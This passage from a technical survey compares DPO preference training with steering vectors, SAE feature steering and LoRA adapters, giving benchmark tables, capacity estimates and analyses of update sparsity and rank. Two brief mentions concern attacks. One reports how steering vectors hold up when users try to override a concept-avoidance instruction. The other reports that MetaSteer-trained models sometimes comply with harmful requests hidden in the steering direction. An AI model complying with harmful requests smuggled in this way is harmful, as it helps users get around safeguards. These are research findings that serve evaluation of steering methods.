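Here $\Delta\rho_{j,k}$ is the difference for later feature $j$ in pair $k$, and $g_i(x_k)$ is 1 if prompt feature $i$ is unusually active in that pair's prompt and 0 otherwise. A strongly negative entry means that the later feature appears more in rejected responses for prompts of a certain kind.

For each new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most active features, adds up their rows in the table and picks the 16 later features with the lowest totals. It weakens each of those 16 only on tokens where that feature is already active. The method has no loss and therefore no beta. The nearest equivalent is the strength of the edit, which is set to 0.2 of the largest feature on the token.

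Wedgwood and colleagues built the table from 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Their baselines included DPO on the same pairs, a dense steering vector, a fixed set of SAE features, and an instruction added to the prompt. GPT-4o graded MT-Bench, and Llama 3 70B judged AlpacaEval without length correction.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
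|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 3.91 | 17.5% | 4.39 | 21.1% | 4.12 | 13.5% |
| DPO | 4.36 | 15.8% | 5.05 | 17.4% | 5.52 | 24.6% |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 19.3% | 5.02 | 20.0% | 4.86 | 17.8% |
| Dense vector | 4.32 | 16.9% | 4.36 | 18.9% | 4.48 | 13.0% |
| Fixed SAE features | 3.49 | 9.3% | 4.33 | 13.6% | 3.24 | 8.6% |
| Added instruction | 3.84 | 15.3% | 4.60 | 22.5% | 3.88 | 11.7% |

DSPA matched DPO on the two Gemma models, but there DPO scored lower on AlpacaEval than the SFT model, which suggests that those DPO runs were poorly tuned. Wedgwood and colleagues say they tried only a limited range of settings. On Qwen3-8B, where DPO improved both scores substantially, DSPA trailed it by 0.66 points on MT-Bench and almost seven percentage points on AlpacaEval. Unlike FSRL, DSPA did little damage on other tasks. Scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, hardly changed.

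DSPA's advantage is clearer when data or computing power is scarce. With only 250 preference pairs, DSPA scored 4.69 on MT-Bench for Qwen3-8B, while DPO scored 4.34. For Gemma-2-9B, DSPA scored 4.82 and DPO 4.10. For Gemma-2-2B, however, DSPA scored 3.95, barely above the SFT model's score. Building the table for Qwen3-8B took about 50 minutes on one GPU, while DPO needed nearly 12 hours on four. That comparison leaves out the computation needed for the SAEs that DSPA requires. For the Gemma models, the researchers also fine-tuned existing SAEs on dialogue data. In an ablation with a different judge, using the original SAE instead lowered Gemma-2-9B's MT-Bench score from 3.48 to 3.04.

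DSPA's edits also indicate what UltraFeedback rewards. A language model sorted the 50 features that DSPA weakens most on Gemma-2-9B, the 50 it would strengthen most, and 50 random ones into categories, and no person checked its labels. "Discourse" features, which manage the conversation through hedges, polite openings or requests for clarification, made up 34 of the first group, 28 of the second and 15 of the random sample. Features for topics and content were rarer than in the random sample, and only one feature directly concerned safety. This is consistent with FSRL's finding that the preferences have little to do with safety or honesty. But features for structure, such as lists and code, were also rare, so the two studies' findings differ on which aspects of style matter.

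### Steering vectors and LoRA on the same objective

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used reference-free preference steering (RePS) to train steering vectors and LoRA adapters on the same preference pairs, so the two can be compared directly. They aimed to make a model work a given concept, such as apple trees, into its answers. In each pair, the preferred response $y_c$ contains the concept, and the rejected response $y$ is an ordinary answer. Each concept gets its own vector or adapter, trained on 72 pairs.

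An earlier method, BiPO, had trained steering vectors with a version of the DPO loss. Wu and colleagues suspected that comparing the policy with a reference model holds it back, because the unmodified model finds the desired responses very unlikely. RePS instead starts from SimPO and passes this difference through the usual log-sigmoid loss:

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y_c|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{steer}}(y_c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{steer}}(y \mid x)$$

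$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

RePS computes beta from the unmodified model instead of having the user choose it. Beta applies to only one of the two responses, and it grows as the unmodified model assigns that response a lower probability. RePS therefore does use a reference model, but only to set this weight. A second term swaps the two responses while removing the steering direction from the activations, so the same vector can later suppress the concept.

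The tests used AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades how well an answer includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score runs from 0 to 2. "Imitation" in the table means training on the steered responses alone, as in SFT.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
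| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector, imitation | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA, imitation | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

RePS beat imitation on every test for both the vector and LoRA, but only by about 0.01 to 0.10. BiPO never scored above 0.22 on the models the researchers tried it on. LoRA beat the vector on the 2B model but lost to it on the two largest models and on one of the two 9B tests. LoRA can represent more complicated changes than a single vector, so its poor results on large models probably reflect the small dataset or the settings. Wu and colleagues gave both methods equal tuning budgets but say a wider search might have helped LoRA, which they applied to four layers at rank 4.

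For models with at least 9 billion parameters, asking the model to include the concept worked better than both methods. Vectors were more useful for keeping a concept out when a user tried to override the instruction to avoid it. Under such attacks, the 27B model scored 0.73 with a RePS vector and 0.28 with a system prompt placed before the user's message.

These experiments included no full fine-tuning, and adding apple trees to an answer is a much narrower goal than making answers better. Two more recent papers extend preference-trained steering. *YaPO* (2026) uses preferences to learn a fixed set of SAE feature strengths instead of a dense vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) reports that an objective balancing preference against general usefulness beat its baselines with local weight updates, LoRA and steering vectors.

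### MetaSteer and low-rank changes to attention

MetaSteer, from September 2026, trains one adapter to handle any concept, including those absent from its training data. Jafari and colleagues describe it as a nonlinear form of steering whose effect depends on the context. The adapter is a rank-16 LoRA on the four attention matrices of every layer, trained with standard DPO at a beta of 0.1. Any LoRA adapter on attention matrices has effects that depend on the context, so MetaSteer differs from other such adapters in its training data.

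Each prompt contains an instruction followed by a "steering direction" written in words. The preferred response includes the named concept, and the rejected one is an ordinary answer. The Llama and Qwen models trained on about 165,000 pairs, but these covered only 142 instructions, each combined with many concepts. All pairs with the same instruction share one rejected response, so the training signal comes almost entirely from whether the concept appears.

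The researchers compared MetaSteer with the best method they knew for each benchmark, which was prompting on AxBench. CLaS-Bench tests whether a model answers in a requested language and is scored out of 100.

| Model | AxBench: prompting | AxBench: MetaSteer | CLaS-Bench: best earlier method | CLaS-Bench: MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
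| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 94.0 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 62.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 80.4 | 81.6 |

MetaSteer led on both benchmarks for every model, with the largest gains on the smaller models. On a third benchmark, which asks for answers that express a personality trait, MetaSteer and prompting both scored between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5, so there was almost no room for them to differ. The AxBench gains came mainly from including the concept more often. On the Gemma and Qwen models, MetaSteer followed the original instruction less well than prompting. With Gemma-2-2B, it scored 1.47 on that part, compared with 1.77 for prompting.

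MetaSteer's AxBench scores can't be compared with those of RePS. Prompting scored 1.05 on Gemma-2-2B in one paper and about 0.7 in the other, so the two evaluations must differ. The judging is also uncertain. When three language models graded several steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.83 for LoRA outputs but only 0.33 for DPO outputs. Jafari and colleagues suggest that DPO may express concepts more subtly.

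The adapter preserved general knowledge much better than FSRL preserved mathematics. MMLU scores changed by less than one point on all the models tested, and TruthfulQA scores changed by between −0.4 and +2.9 points on the six models in the table. However, the models sometimes complied with harmful requests when the harmful part was in the steering direction and the instruction looked harmless.

MetaSteer is LoRA trained with DPO, so the useful comparisons would be DPO with full fine-tuning and supervised LoRA, both on the same pairs. The main results include neither, so they show that LoRA with DPO can teach a model to follow a new kind of request, but not how much the low-rank restriction reduces quality.

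### DPO, steering and SFT on the same values

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, compared LoRA trained with DPO against steering and against LoRA trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They tried to make three models care less about a chosen value, such as security or achievement, using 594 short statements of values. DPO and steering used pairs of statements for and against the value, while SFT taught the model to give the statements low ratings. They then tested whether the models' verdicts on everyday conflicts described on Reddit moved in the intended direction. The table gives the average movement, with positive numbers for movement in that direction.

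| Model | LoRA with SFT | LoRA with DPO | Steering, attention output | Steering, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | −0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | −3.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | −0.4% |

DPO and steering both had little effect or pushed the model the wrong way, so the results don't favour either. SFT worked much better with the same LoRA approach, so the adapter's capacity can't explain why DPO failed. The format of the training examples may matter more, because SFT trained the models to give a rating, which is closer to giving a verdict than choosing between two statements is.

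## Why a small update may be enough

Adapters that train under 1% of a model's parameters often come within a few points of full fine-tuning. Researchers have suggested three reasons: the training signal may contain little information, even full fine-tuning may change only a few weights, or training may mostly push the model's hidden states in one direction. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of training, so each reason needs to be checked for DPO.

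### How much information an adapter has to store

According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA can match full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity to store what the model learns from the data. The company's researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition.

The SFT experiments measured the loss over one epoch of training on Tulu 3's instruction data and on part of OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it for a while and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so an adapter that runs out of capacity learns less efficiently instead of stopping at a fixed limit.

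When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems, LoRA with rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. On a larger and harder set, Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace with LoRA of every rank tested as with full fine-tuning.

The reason they give is that a reward contains very little information. In the algorithm they used, the update for a response $y$ is proportional to

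$$a\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $a$ is the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the average for its group. The model wrote $y$ itself, so the gradient term tells it nothing new about which answers earn a reward. All such information comes through the single number $a$, which is worth about one bit if an answer is simply right or wrong. With 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each, the whole run supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 6 million bits.

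SFT, by contrast, learns from every token. A typical loss is about 1 bit per token, so 1,000 examples of 320 tokens contain about 320,000 bits, as many as the whole reinforcement learning run. This is an upper limit, because it counts all the bits the model would need to memorise the text exactly.

An adapter's placement matters as well as its size. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million in the feed-forward matrices, and adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no gain. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, by an amount that didn't depend on rank. This may be because the product $BA$ is harder to optimise than a full matrix. Both methods reached their best loss with small batches, so this weakness may not matter much in practice.

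### The same count for DPO

The experiments did not include DPO, but the count is easy to repeat for a dataset of 60,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback. Each label picks one of two responses, so it supplies at most one bit.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| 60,000 pairs, labels only | 60,000 |
| 60,000 pairs, each the best and worst of five responses | 260,000 |
| Reinforcement learning run on mathematics | 320,000 |
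| Capacity of a rank-1 adapter | 6 million |
| 60,000 pairs, every token of two 300-token responses | 36 million |
| Capacity of a rank-16 adapter | 96 million |

A rank-1 adapter has 100 times the capacity needed to absorb the labels alone. But DPO may absorb much more than the labels. At the start of training, swapping the two labels of a pair only reverses the sign of its gradient, so the rest of the gradient depends on every token of both responses. If another model wrote the responses, they contain information that the policy doesn't have.

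The figure of 36 million bits is probably much too high, since DPO doesn't need to memorise either response. The true requirement lies somewhere between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 600. Rank 16 has enough capacity even for the higher estimate, but rank 1 does not. If the policy writes its own responses and a reward model picks the best and worst of five, DPO is closer to reinforcement learning. That choice has 20 possible outcomes, so it carries about 4.3 bits per prompt. Low ranks should therefore be less of a handicap when the policy generates the pairs.

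DPO runs give mixed results on whether higher rank helps. In the LoRTA experiments, ranks above 1 did not improve held-out loss. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, rank 128 beat rank 8 by three points on AlpacaEval 2 and one point on Arena-Hard. By this count, rank 8 can already hold 48 million bits, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Sparse updates of nearly full rank

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but in preference training it often seems to change only a minority. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if its stored value had moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 3 8B and 95.2% in Tulu 3 70B. In models trained with KTO, ORPO and SimPO, between 77% and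 96% of the weights were unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

They then repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained one. In the two models, 94% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all agreed to within 0.0001. This method saves no computation by itself, because finding the right weights takes a complete run of full fine-tuning. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

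The sparse update changes 18.6% of an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1.5 billion weights, which is roughly 30 times the size of a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO updates to Tulu 3 8B had on average 99.8% of the highest possible rank, whereas a LoRA update is low-rank by design. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has full rank, although only 0.02% of its entries are non-zero.

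A rank-16 adapter can't reproduce such an update, but this may not count against LoRA, because rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the strength of each direction using the singular value decomposition. One of the models was Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with full fine-tuning and DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In a control run, half of the pairs had their labels swapped at random, so there was no overall preference to learn. "Energy" in the table means the sum of the squared strengths.

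| Update | Directions with at least 1% of the top strength | Directions needed for 90% of the energy | Energy in the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 96.6% | 53.6% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 53.7% | 5.7% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 71.6% | 0.6% |

A DPO update is almost indistinguishable from noise by the simple count in the first column. The last column shows that it has a few strong directions, although many weak ones still hold most of the energy. In a matrix with 896 possible directions, capturing 90% of the energy would take about 480 of them, so no ordinary LoRA adapter could closely copy the update.

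LoRA may not need to copy the update from full fine-tuning, because very different updates can teach similar preferences. Altaf ran DPO twice with different seeds and mostly different pairs. The models ranked 65% and 74% of about 190 held-out pairs correctly, but the cosine between their weight updates was only 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. A model trained on swapped labels got 51% right, no better than chance, yet its update had the same size and almost exactly the same shape. Most of the rank therefore seems to come from the training process rather than the preferences. AdamW probably contributes, because it rescales each entry of the gradient separately and can turn a low-rank gradient into a high-rank update.

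The weaker directions can still matter, however. In another test, Altaf kept only about the strongest eighth of the directions in Qwen3-0.6B's whole post-training update, and accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell by 4.2 points. Halving the weaker directions instead of removing them did no harm. But that update covers much more than preference training, and cutting it down afterwards is harsher than training at low rank, where the remaining directions can adjust.

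### Whether number precision produces the sparsity

Much of the sparsity appears to come from rounding, which hides very small updates when weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappear in bf16, the usual 16-bit format. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, AdamW would need roughly 160 steps in the same direction to change the stored value of a weight of 0.02.

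In Altaf's early runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. With 32-bit weights, all but about 0.001% changed in every run, including the DPO runs.

Studies of reinforcement learning suggest the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured weight changes in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that the sparsity appeared when the software converted the 32-bit weights to a less precise format. In *The Path Not Taken* (2025), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues eliminated most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. They also criticise the fixed tolerance of 0.00001, because the spacing between neighbouring bf16 values depends on the size of the weight.

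Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model influences which weights change more, while rounding only hides the smaller changes elsewhere. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data. In one middle layer, for any two runs, about 58% of the weights that changed in either run changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

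The sparsity of DPO's updates also varies with the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparsity mainly to training on responses close to what the model would already write. After DPO on unfamiliar responses, without earlier SFT on similar data, fewer than 8% of the weights were unchanged. This fits the rounding explanation if unfamiliar responses move the weights further.

Rounding can also inflate rank, because it adds a little noise in every direction. In the released OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, 39% of the weights were identical before and after the DPO stage. Only 13% of the update's directions were stronger than rounding alone could produce, according to Altaf. The 99.8% figure for Tulu 3 may include some of the same noise. But the updates in Altaf's own DPO runs with 32-bit weights also had nearly full rank, so rounding can't be the only cause.

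DPO makes small changes to a model's weights. The DPO stage of OLMo 2 changed the weights by less than half a percent of their overall size, while SFT changed them by 9.8%. This makes the retraining result less striking. Half a percent of a weight of 0.02 is 0.0001, so two models whose weights agree to within 0.0001 may both have stayed close to their starting point. A small change isn't necessarily low-rank, but it may leave less for an adapter to reproduce.

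### DPO as a shift in one direction

Another argument concerns the model's activations instead of its weights. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that DPO works much like a steering vector, adding roughly the same vector to the final hidden state for every prompt. If so, even a very small adapter should be able to produce the same effect.

The argument starts from the same fact as the explanation of likelihood displacement: with two single-token answers, training pushes the final hidden state $h$ along the difference between the tokens' vectors, $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. To see why, write out the log-probability of a single-token answer $y$:

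$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \langle h, W_y \rangle - \log \sum_z e^{\langle h, W_z \rangle}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for both answers. Subtracting one log-probability from the other removes it:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle h, v \rangle, \qquad v = W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$$

The reference model only subtracts a constant from this difference, which gives the margin $m$. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the hidden state is therefore

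$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,v$$

Lowering the loss means moving $h$ along $v$. For a given pair of tokens, the prompt and beta affect the strength of the push but not its direction.

The identity is exact, but Jafari and colleagues point out that it doesn't establish a common direction for all training pairs. The vector $v$ depends on the two tokens, so a pair that begins with "Golden" and "In" gives a different vector from one that begins with "Yes" and "No". The algebra doesn't require the two vectors to be similar.

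For longer responses, the identity holds only at the first position where the two responses differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel. If two 300-token responses already differ at the first token, the identity covers one position out of 300.

Training also can't move $h$ directly. It changes weights, and these affect each prompt's hidden state differently. To get from the identity to a shared shift, Raina and colleagues need the approximation

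$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^*$$

where $h_0$ is the hidden state before training and $d^*$ is the same for all prompts. This treats the effect of training as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes, and it still assumes a common direction. Experiments have to show whether one exists.

Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO at a beta of 1 on two preference datasets and measured how training shifted the final hidden state on held-out prompts. The cosine similarity between each prompt's shift and the average shift was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's hidden states almost restored the original behaviour.

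Such high cosines are compatible with weight updates of nearly full rank. Suppose the input to a layer is $\mu + z$, where $\mu$ is common to all prompts and $z$ varies. An update $\Delta W$ then changes the output by

$$\Delta W \mu + \Delta W z$$

If the first term is much larger, the outputs all move in nearly the same direction, whatever the rank of $\Delta W$.

But a large common shift doesn't necessarily represent the preferences. The model hadn't been through SFT, so part of the shift could come from learning to write like an assistant. The study has no control with swapped labels, like Altaf's, which would help separate the effect of the preferences from that of learning the style. It also treats the average shift as the token difference $v$, without measuring how well they agree. The study's beta of 1 is ten times the usual default and tends to keep the model closer to its starting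 point, where a linear approximation works best.

If one direction were enough, a fixed steering vector should do about as well as DPO. But in the DSPA experiments on Qwen3-8B, the dense vector scored about a point lower than DPO on MT-Bench, although a vector trained on the DPO loss might do better. A rank-1 LoRA adapter also adds a single direction to a layer's output, but it is more flexible than a fixed vector because the amount it adds depends on the input.

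Jafari and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they trained LoRA with DPO to follow many steering concepts. For 150 concepts, they compared the average shift in hidden states with a steering vector for the same concept. The two agreed well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for changes that depend on the content, such as how to frame an argument. Low agreement rules out only that particular vector, so another fixed direction might still work. Still, the result suggests that a single direction works best when the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones in the same way on every prompt.
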